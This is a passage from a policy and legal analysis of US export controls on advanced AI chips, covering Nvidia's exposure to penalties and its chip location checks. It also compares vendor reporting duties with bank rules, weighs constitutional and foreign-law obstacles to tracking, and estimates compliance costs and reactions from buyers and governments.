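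Now suppose Nvidia waits three months. Its staff update the firmware on all 63 servers that hold the chips, and it sells another 500 chips for the same customer. If BIS counted each server as a separate violation, the maximum civil penalty for the updates would be 63 × $374,474, or about $23.6 million. At $35,000 a chip, the second order would be worth about $17.5 million, and the maximum penalty for it would be twice that, $35 million. The total of about $59 million is less than Nvidia's revenue for six hours.

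The fine is therefore the smallest of Nvidia's risks. BIS could revoke its export privileges, and prosecutors could use the three months of failed checks as evidence that it acted willfully. A competitor that had never installed location checks could legally have provided the same updates and made the same sale if it had no other warning.

### The dispute over past data center deals

Vendors may face similar questions about chips they sold years ago, because BIS and the industry disagree about what the law required before November 2026. The dispute covers sales and rentals to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

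The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required a license for those sales on November 17, 2023. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved most of the requirement to another section of the EAR, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. On May 31, 2026, BIS maintained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the 2023 requirement had applied all along.

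According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the administration "left the door open" during the same year. Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times puts the gap at 18 months, but only a little over 12 passed between the announcement and the guidance. BIS can reasonably argue that it suspended only the new parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters can reply that the requirement was by then part of the rule, which BIS had told its staff not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren had already asked Congress's audit agency, in November 2025, to decide whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act.

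The argument over rentals is newer. In the November rule, BIS calls its control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls", since companies already needed a license to export chips "for" a business headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about earlier data center deals as "significant but contestable". Much may depend on what "for" means. If an operator in Johor bought 5,000 chips to fill a five-year contract with one Chinese tenant, BIS can plausibly say the chips were for that tenant from the start. BIS would find it much harder to say this about a general cloud service whose customers change.

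Operators can also point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions in which BIS treated cloud computing as outside the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from them that US export controls did not bar such rentals before the new rule. That seems the better view for ordinary cloud services. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) that an agency may not punish companies without fair notice of the standard they broke. But BIS may never have to win this argument, because it can cut off a company's supply of chips without proving that the company did anything wrong in 2025. It has threatened existing data centers with "future export restrictions".

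The dispute matters to Nvidia because, if an old deal was illegal, servicing the chips could be illegal too. The May guidance says that "bona fide operators" of data centers need not stop using or servicing chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells takes this to mean that such work would not violate General Prohibition Ten. But Holland & Knight (2026) observes that BIS neither defined a bona fide operator nor gave a timeline. The sentence also does not mention vendors. Megaspeed could be an awkward case because it is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

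Nvidia has warned its customers that the November rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Companies can send BIS objections until January 19, 2027.

### Safe harbors and the example of banks

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it follows certain steps. One for chip tracking could let a vendor keep servicing a chip for 30 days after a failed check, as long as the vendor reports the failure to BIS within ten days. It could also bar BIS from using the failed check as evidence about earlier sales. A vendor that already knew of the smuggling from another source would get no protection.

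The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act allows time for repairs, but its reporting and enforcement provisions include no immunity. BIS could promise not to seek civil penalties, but only Congress could reliably block customer lawsuits or limit what the Justice Department may prosecute.

Banks have had such an arrangement for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, they must report to the Treasury any suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days of spotting them.

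| | Banks | Chip vendors, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Looking** | Must run a monitoring program | No general duty after delivery |
| **Reporting** | Must report suspicious transactions | No general duty to report another company's violation |
| **Protection** | Customers cannot sue over a report | None specific to reporting |
| **Telling the customer** | Forbidden | Allowed, and often necessary to investigate |

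A bank's duty to look for suspicious transactions matters most. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, one of prosecutors' main complaints was that it had left 92% of its transaction volume out of automated monitoring for six years. Staying ignorant therefore gives a bank no legal advantage, though it can still give a chip vendor one.

The secrecy rule would also be useful for chips. In the Bangkok example, Nvidia has to ask the cloud company for its license, which would alert a smuggler. A confidential report to BIS would let investigators decide whether to ask first.

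Banks' experience also shows that a duty to report can produce too many reports. Banks filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, or 12,600 a day. Regulators punish a missed report far more readily than a useless one, so banks report nearly anything that looks suspicious. Előd Takáts modeled this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) and showed that higher fines for failing to report can leave the government with less useful information. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, investigators followed up on a median of only 4% of banks' reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because agencies also search old reports when they open a case.

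Chip reports should be easier to handle. Few chips break down. Network faults would cause many more failed checks, but BIS could ask for a single report when a whole site stops responding.

The greater danger is that vendors will drop risky customers, as banks have done. GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts in the previous few years because of money-laundering risk. Most of those customers could at least try another bank, but a small cloud company in Jakarta that loses Nvidia has few alternatives besides AMD. Nvidia might also suspect such a company mainly because it is new and in Indonesia, so a reporting law should not let vendors refuse service based on location alone.

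Immunity could protect vendors that report customers in bad faith. One federal appeals court held in *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003) that a bank is protected even if nobody shows that it reported in good faith. That may be acceptable for banks, which rarely gain by reporting a customer, but Nvidia could gain by reporting one that was switching to AMD's chips. Congress would do better to protect only reports made in good faith.

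### Whether vendors make good gatekeepers

*Gatekeepers* (1986), by Reinier Kraakman, is the standard account of when to hold one company liable for another's crimes. A gatekeeper is someone who can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, as an accountant can by refusing to sign a set of accounts. Kraakman argued that liability makes sense when four conditions hold: ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoers, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in, the gatekeeper can reliably stop the misconduct, and the law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

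Chip smuggling clearly meets the first condition and probably the second, because fines do little to deter shell companies and vendors gain little by checking. Location checks could meet the fourth.

Reliability is the weak point of using vendors as gatekeepers. Kraakman worried that wrongdoers could go to a more obliging gatekeeper. Nvidia's dominance mostly removes that worry for chips it sells directly, but not for chips that smugglers buy from resellers.

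Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", who only decide whom to let in, from "chaperones", who monitor a continuing relationship. A vendor that screens buyers is a bouncer, and checking the location of its chips would make it a chaperone. The chaperone role suits this problem better because chips are usually diverted after the sale.

Rory Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), which deals with companies more like Nvidia, found that US agencies routinely make the largest firms police smaller ones, as when they have Facebook monitor how app developers handle data. The large firm writes inspection rights into its contracts and pressures or punishes those who break the rules. Making Nvidia monitor cloud companies would therefore be less novel than its critics suggest. Van Loo is concerned about accountability, because an agency has to publish its rules and hear objections, while a large company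 can use a contract to punish a smaller one without doing either. For chips, the remedy would be for BIS to examine how the vendor treats customers as well as how many smugglers it finds.

### When a vendor acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict a private company acting on its own. If Congress required chip tracking, a customer could argue that the government was searching its property through Nvidia.

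The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railroads to test their crews for alcohol and drugs after serious accidents, and allowed but did not require tests after certain safety violations. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal barriers to them, made clear that it wanted them, and reserved a right to the results. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable because of the danger to the public.

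By that standard, Nvidia was acting privately when it first offered Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool. If BIS required location checks and collected the results, Nvidia would very probably be acting for the government. Nvidia's plan to require the tool for foreign neoclouds falls somewhere between, because Nvidia announced the requirement itself but did so under heavy pressure from Congress and described the results as useful for BIS audits.

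Requiring vendors to report violations they find, without requiring them to search, would carry less constitutional risk. Internet companies must report child sexual abuse images they find, but federal law does not require them to search for any. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the reporting duty did not turn AOL's own scanning of email into a government search. Copying that model for chips would bring back the incentive not to look, which supporters of a vendor duty want to remove.

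A location check would probably be lawful even if Nvidia acted for the government. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal agents arranged for a suspect to buy a can of ether with a radio beeper inside. The Supreme Court held that handing over the can was lawful, but that agents needed a warrant to track it inside a private home. A data center is not a home, and a check that locates a chip to within 50 miles reveals little about what goes on inside.

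Tenants' records are more sensitive. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels could not first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the request. Audits of American data centers would need a similar safeguard.

Most of the chips in question are abroad, where these protections are narrower. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), it held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the Constitution, even if affiliated with American ones. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has no Fourth Amendment objection. Microsoft could raise one about its own servers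 in Johor, but a subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia might not be able to.

Giving vendors the power to punish is a separate constitutional problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their workers set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court has since allowed private bodies to help regulators who make the final decisions, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company calculated the fees for a telephone subsidy fund. A vendor that runs location checks and sends BIS the results fits that pattern.

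A law that gave vendors authority to cut customers off would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the brokerage industry's private regulator probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision. If Congress required Nvidia to disable the chips of customers who fail a check, the law should let BIS hear the customer's side first. Nvidia can still refuse new sales for its own business reasons, subject to antitrust law.

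### Conflicts with foreign law

BIS officers need a host government's consent to inspect a data center because a state may not exercise its power inside another state without permission, a principle the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927.

A private auditor can usually enter a data center under a contract with its owner, but some countries restrict this too. Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code punishes people who carry out official acts for a foreign state in Switzerland without authorization. An auditor who inspected a Zurich data center on BIS's instructions might be committing a crime, even with the owner's permission. The US government could avoid this by getting the host government's consent when it approves the chips for export.

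Privacy law is a smaller obstacle to location checks than to audits. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about people. A chip's serial number and rough location usually reveal nothing about anyone, but rental records may name individual customers and staff. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud providers to guard nonpersonal data held in the EU against foreign government access that would break European law. An operator in Frankfurt could probably let Nvidia check its chips but might have to refuse to give BIS its tenants' files. The June text of the Chip Security Act would require Commerce to explain how its rule applies in countries with data privacy or data localization laws, and to allow flexibility where those laws require it.

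China's laws conflict with the controls more directly. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bars organizations from carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" that a foreign government takes against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. Under separate rules from the same year, the commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with particular foreign laws. The Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

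A Chinese internet company's Malaysian subsidiary might fail a location check. If Nvidia then stops supporting the subsidiary's servers, it obeys American law, but the parent can sue it in Beijing. If Nvidia asks the parent for records stored in Shanghai to pass to BIS, the parent may be legally unable to provide them. Its failure to answer would then count against it as an unresolved red flag, even if the chips had never left Malaysia.

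Beijing has other ways to retaliate. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated China's antimonopoly law in connection with its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia would almost certainly follow American law if forced to choose, since its business depends on American customers and software. But Chinese authorities could act against its employees in China, so BIS has good reason to make such decisions under its own name rather than leave them to the vendor.

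## What an enforcement role would cost vendors and their customers

Checking where its chips are would cost Nvidia very little compared with what it earns. It could lose much more if customers who object to the checks stop buying, though few buyers seem to have left over US oversight so far. Most of the losses Nvidia has reported come from the export controls themselves rather than from proposals to track chips.

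### What the official estimate counts

The Congressional Budget Office based its May 1, 2026 estimate on the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. The office expects BIS to need ten more full-time-equivalent employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, which accounts for all of the $12 million in federal spending through 2031. They would finish the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. Their tasks do not include inspecting data centers, so the government would spend more if Commerce chose audits and sent its own officials.

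Although the bill is meant to catch smugglers, the office also expects it to expose "very few" additional people and companies to penalties.

The office estimates that the bill's mandate would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the 2026 threshold for private-sector mandates under federal law. That estimate excludes nearly all the disputed costs. No company has a right to an export license, so the law on mandates does not count new conditions for getting one, such as location checks or audits that Commerce might require. The mandate is only to answer Commerce's requests for information, and it applies to companies that need no license but help make, sell or transfer the chips.

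The office assumes that these companies would have the information "readily available". That is reasonable for sales records, but less so if Commerce wants to know where every chip is now and who is using it. Even sales records may take some work to compile accurately, as Nvidia's reported undercount of sales to Megaspeed suggests.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. At that rate, it takes in $214 million in revenue about every four hours.

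Nobody has published a good estimate of what the security mechanisms themselves would cost, but a rough calculation is possible. If Nvidia ran 500 landmark servers at $50,000 a year each and employed 150 engineers and support staff at $400,000 each, it would spend $85 million a year, or about $14 for each of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be less than half a percent of the price of a $35,000 chip.

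Delay could cost customers more than monitoring does. A cloud company that rents out chips for $2 an hour each would lose up to $48,000 in revenue for every day that an order of 1,000 chips was delayed. A 30-day wait for a license or for approval of its security plan would cost it up to about $1.4 million, while four audits a year, at perhaps $25,000 each, would cost $100,000. Customers therefore have good reason to care whether tracking speeds up licenses, which supporters of the Chip Security Act hope for but the bill does not guarantee.

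### Sales lost to the controls

Nvidia's largest reported loss came from the license requirement for the H20. Nvidia learned of the requirement on April 9, 2025, after selling $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter.

| Loss or missed sale | Amount | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| H20 inventory and purchase commitments, quarter to April 2025 | $4.5 billion charge | US license requirement |
| H20s that Nvidia could not ship in the same quarter | $2.5 billion of revenue | US license requirement |
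| H20 sales under the licenses of August 2025 | About $60 million, against hopes of up to $5 billion in a single quarter | Nvidia cited "geopolitical issues" |
| Data center chips for China, quarter to January 2027 | None forecast, after $2.4 billion the quarter before | Nvidia stopped shipping, despite US approval |

The first two amounts may count some of the same chips, so they should not be added. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, hoped for the $5 billion. The last row is based on *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) and Nvidia's forecast.

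China now matters much less to Nvidia's results than it did. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the quarter's revenue, and Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter without counting any data center chip sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing.

None of these losses came from a duty to monitor chips. Such a duty would first cost Nvidia its revenue from chips that smugglers buy, which it could hardly ask Congress to protect. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips. At $35,000 each, that is $4.9 billion, or under 4% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that covered most of 2024. The real loss would be smaller, because that price includes the rest of the server and lawful customers were waiting for the same chips.

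Vendors have a fairer complaint that enforcement could drive away lawful customers. In the latest quarter, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The foreign neoclouds that Nvidia plans to monitor are probably in this second group. If tracking reduced the group's purchases by 1%, Nvidia would lose $475 million in sales a quarter, far more than it would plausibly spend on the checks.

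It is hard to tell from Nvidia's accounts how much of its revenue is at risk, because the company has never reported sales by where its chips end up. In fiscal 2025 it billed $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore, though few of the products went there. In the quarter to July 2025, Singapore billings rose 80% to $10.1 billion, while billings to China fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion. Some readers saw numbers like these as a sign of smuggling. But Nvidia said, according to Fortune, that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data center revenue it billed to Singapore that quarter.

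Caro notes that Nvidia has since switched to counting revenue by where the customer has its headquarters. This is no better for locating chips. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion of revenue in the latest quarter, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (2026), a newsletter by Second Order by TKN that cites the Taipei Times. Many of them build servers and ship them to buyers elsewhere. A monitoring duty would at least give Nvidia a much better idea of where its market is.

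### The H20 backdoor dispute

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would let the company sell the H20 chip again. The regulator told Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and provide supporting documents. It pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also said that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

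Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and the regulator never made public any evidence of one in the H20.

Nvidia lost sales in China despite the denial. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to pause production. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese internet companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The Chinese government was still objecting to the H20 on security grounds in November, according to S&P Global (2025).

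Opponents of tracking can fairly say that the proposal alone hurt trust in American chips. The Chip Security Act was only a bill in July 2025, when China's regulator cited it against a chip that had no location check. A law would strengthen Beijing's argument.

But Beijing had other reasons to reject the H20. It wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. According to the Financial Times, officials had also taken offense when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The tracking proposal therefore probably did not cause all, or even most, of the lost sales. Beijing could still have objected to the chip on other grounds if Congress had dropped the bill that summer.

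China's commerce ministry responded to the November 2026 rule on remote access by warning of unspecified countermeasures on November 17, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Nvidia has less to lose from such countermeasures than it did in 2025, because it no longer counts on selling data center chips to China, but its staff there and its other Chinese business are still exposed.

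### How other buyers and governments have reacted

Governments elsewhere have mostly complained about limits on how many chips they can buy, rather than about location checks. When BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned that it restricted some EU members. They argued that selling advanced chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

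Commerce's draft rule of March 2026 came closer to the tracking proposals, because it combined worldwide licensing with monitoring and possible visits by US officials. Capacity's *Washington* (2026), an article in a data center trade publication, argued that the draft threatened "digital sovereignty". Governments in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to their own AI programs, several of them designed to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Under the draft, they would have needed US approval before they could start building. This is a serious objection to worldwide licensing, but it has less force against a check that shows only that a chip is not in China, since such a check gives the US government no say over what a French or Saudi program does with its chips.

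Investors reacted fairly calmly to the draft rule. Capacity reports that Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 1.9% on the news and AMD's by 2.3%, even though the rule would have covered practically every foreign sale.

Gulf buyers have accepted oversight in return for chips, as G42 and Humain did in their deals of November 2025. G42, an Emirati company, had already made a bigger concession. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

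Southeast Asian governments have cooperated too, partly because they want to keep getting chips. Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025 to export or transship American AI chips, and Singapore's officers joined American agents in inspecting Megaspeed. BIS still included both countries on its list of diversion risks in November 2026, so other governments may wonder what they would gain by cooperating.

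Taiwan's economics ministry is considering wider export controls on advanced chips, according to Second Order by TKN. South Korea is more worried about losing access to such chips. Jennifer Hendrixson White, a former US official, told S&P Global that there was "a lot of confusion and anxiety" there in November 2025, after President Trump said he would not let other countries have the most advanced chips.

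### Whether monitoring sends buyers to Huawei

Purchases up to 2025 offer little support for the warning from opponents of tracking that foreign customers will buy Chinese chips if American ones report their location. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but the government backed away within a day, and Huawei said it had not sold any there. Two months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering Ascend chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, apparently only a few thousand, and had not closed any deals.

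Switching to Huawei would be hard, partly because its output is small and Chinese customers want most of it. Software is another obstacle. Caro points out that a laboratory that writes its programs for Nvidia's software cannot easily switch even to cheaper chips, and that AMD sold similar hardware for years and still lost the AI market. If developers would not switch to an American rival to save money, few seem likely to switch to Huawei to avoid a location check.

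This test is imperfect, however, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate US export law, which gave foreign buyers a legal reason to avoid them whatever they thought of tracking. Also, no vendor had yet made monitoring compulsory for a large group of customers. Customers were reacting to shortages and license rules, and some did look for alternatives. Charles Wong, the chief executive of Bifrost AI, told S&P Global in 2025 that customers were diversifying their hardware because they needed "different suppliers, different vendors for everything", but he did not say that they were choosing Chinese suppliers.

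Better evidence should come from Nvidia's plan to require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds outside the United States. If their orders fall behind those of similar American companies that do not have to use the tool, the industry's warning will look much stronger. The comparison would have to account for the November 2026 rule, which also made it harder to sell to neoclouds in five countries. Nvidia is probably the only company with the data for this comparison, and BIS should ask for the results.

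The risk of losing buyers to Huawei seems small for now, but it depends on how the enforcement mechanism works. A location check gives a foreign government little reason to switch, while a chip that stops working unless the US government renews its license gives it a very good reason. The risk will also grow if Huawei solves its memory shortage and has chips to spare for export.

### Who gains when compliance is costly

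Large cloud companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Inspectors check only a sample of servers, so an audit costs roughly the same at a large site as at a small one. Four visits a year at $25,000 each would cost $100 a chip for a company with 1,000 chips and $1 a chip for one with 100,000. These fees wouldn't put either company out of business, but a large company also has lawyers who can answer BIS's questions, several data centers to choose from if one license is late, and a relationship with Nvidia that a newcomer lacks.

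Wong expects restrictions on Blackwell chips to hurt small regional providers disproportionately, because they rely on access to the newest chips to compete. Carmen Li, the founder of Silicon Data, told S&P Global that regional cloud prices rose after China lost access to the H100, as demand shifted to a smaller pool of available chips. Companies that already owned chips presumably gained from the higher prices their customers paid.

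The rules widen the advantage of American companies. The withdrawn March draft would have applied the same licensing requirements to Amazon, Microsoft and Google as to their foreign competitors, according to Capacity. The November 2026 rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States from licensing in the five countries it treats as diversion risks. The Chip Security Act, in its June 2026 text, would let American companies certify their own chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement applies only to neoclouds abroad. The large American clouds are easier to hold responsible, so each exception makes some sense alone, but together they give a company in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta a good reason to complain that American security policy favors its American competitors. Commerce could reduce the problem by letting any operator with a good audit record certify its own chips.

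An enforcement role's effect on competition depends on whether all vendors have the same duty. The Chip Security Act would cover AMD as well as Nvidia, so a buyer could not avoid tracking by switching American suppliers. If AMD needed the same $85 million program and sold a tenth as many chips, it would pay about $144 a chip, ten times as much as Nvidia. That is still small compared with the price of the chip, but the program's cost would be a burden for a startup that sells only a few thousand chips a year. A shared system of landmark servers, open to every vendor for a fee, would help small vendors and might also be easier for BIS to check.

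If Nvidia were the only vendor tracking its chips, AMD could attract customers who want to avoid tracking, including smugglers. This is a good argument for a law requiring all vendors to track their chips, rather than a voluntary program. Nvidia has some reason to want such a law if it plans to keep monitoring its customers anyway.

### Changes inside Nvidia

Nvidia has already reorganized its compliance work, but because of a scandal rather than a new duty to monitor chips. On November 8, 2026, its board began an independent investigation of possible export violations and of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Jensen Huang resigned soon afterward. CBS News wrote that he was "ousted", while the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said the directors unanimously accepted his resignation. Colette Kress became interim chief executive.

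On November 17 Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. It will meet at least quarterly and hire its own outside experts. The company's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily operations. This should make it harder for a sales executive to suppress a warning about a big customer.

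Jones also said that day that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, Tao and Chi (2026) reported in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* for Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The board reinstated him six days later. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with Huang's candor and ability to lead and, after hearing from senior US officials, were confident his return posed no national security risk. The company did not explain what had changed since the previous week. Its shares rose more than 31% before the market opened, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*. Investors evidently cared far more about who ran Nvidia than they had about the March draft rule.

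Nvidia then created three posts: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer, and a vice president for global intelligence and national security. The salaries are trivial for a company this size, but the reporting lines matter. The November 23 announcement had the compliance officer reporting to a board committee. A week later, Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, reported that the officer would answer to Huang instead. Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny* (2026) has the officer reporting to the board. EconoTimes described the officer as reporting to both, which would reconcile the accounts. Even so, the officer may have to tell Huang to drop a customer, and would be in a stronger position to do that if Huang were not one of the officer's bosses.

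The costs of weak compliance have been more visible. On December 4 Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could not file its quarterly report on time because it had found material weaknesses in its internal controls. Senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not disclosed relationships as company policy required, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026), an Associated Press story. Staff also failed to pass on complaints from the company's hotline, Second Order by TKN reports. Nvidia said these weaknesses had not caused errors in its past financial statements, but its auditor PwC's earlier opinion on its controls no longer holds, according to Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026).

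Two of Nvidia's inquiries relate directly to smuggling. The company is checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules. It is also investigating a former executive vice president, Ajay Puri, over his relationship with a former sales leader at Supermicro. Neither inquiry has established a violation. The Taiwan review shows that Nvidia can review past shipments when it has to, but doing so with lawyers and regulators involved probably costs more than checking where the chips were going when they shipped.

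Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Tao and Chi that stronger compliance might lead Nvidia to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge. That could happen if nervous compliance staff refused every unfamiliar customer in Southeast Asia. Clear rules from BIS on which warning signs matter would reduce that danger, because they would not have to guess how cautious to be.
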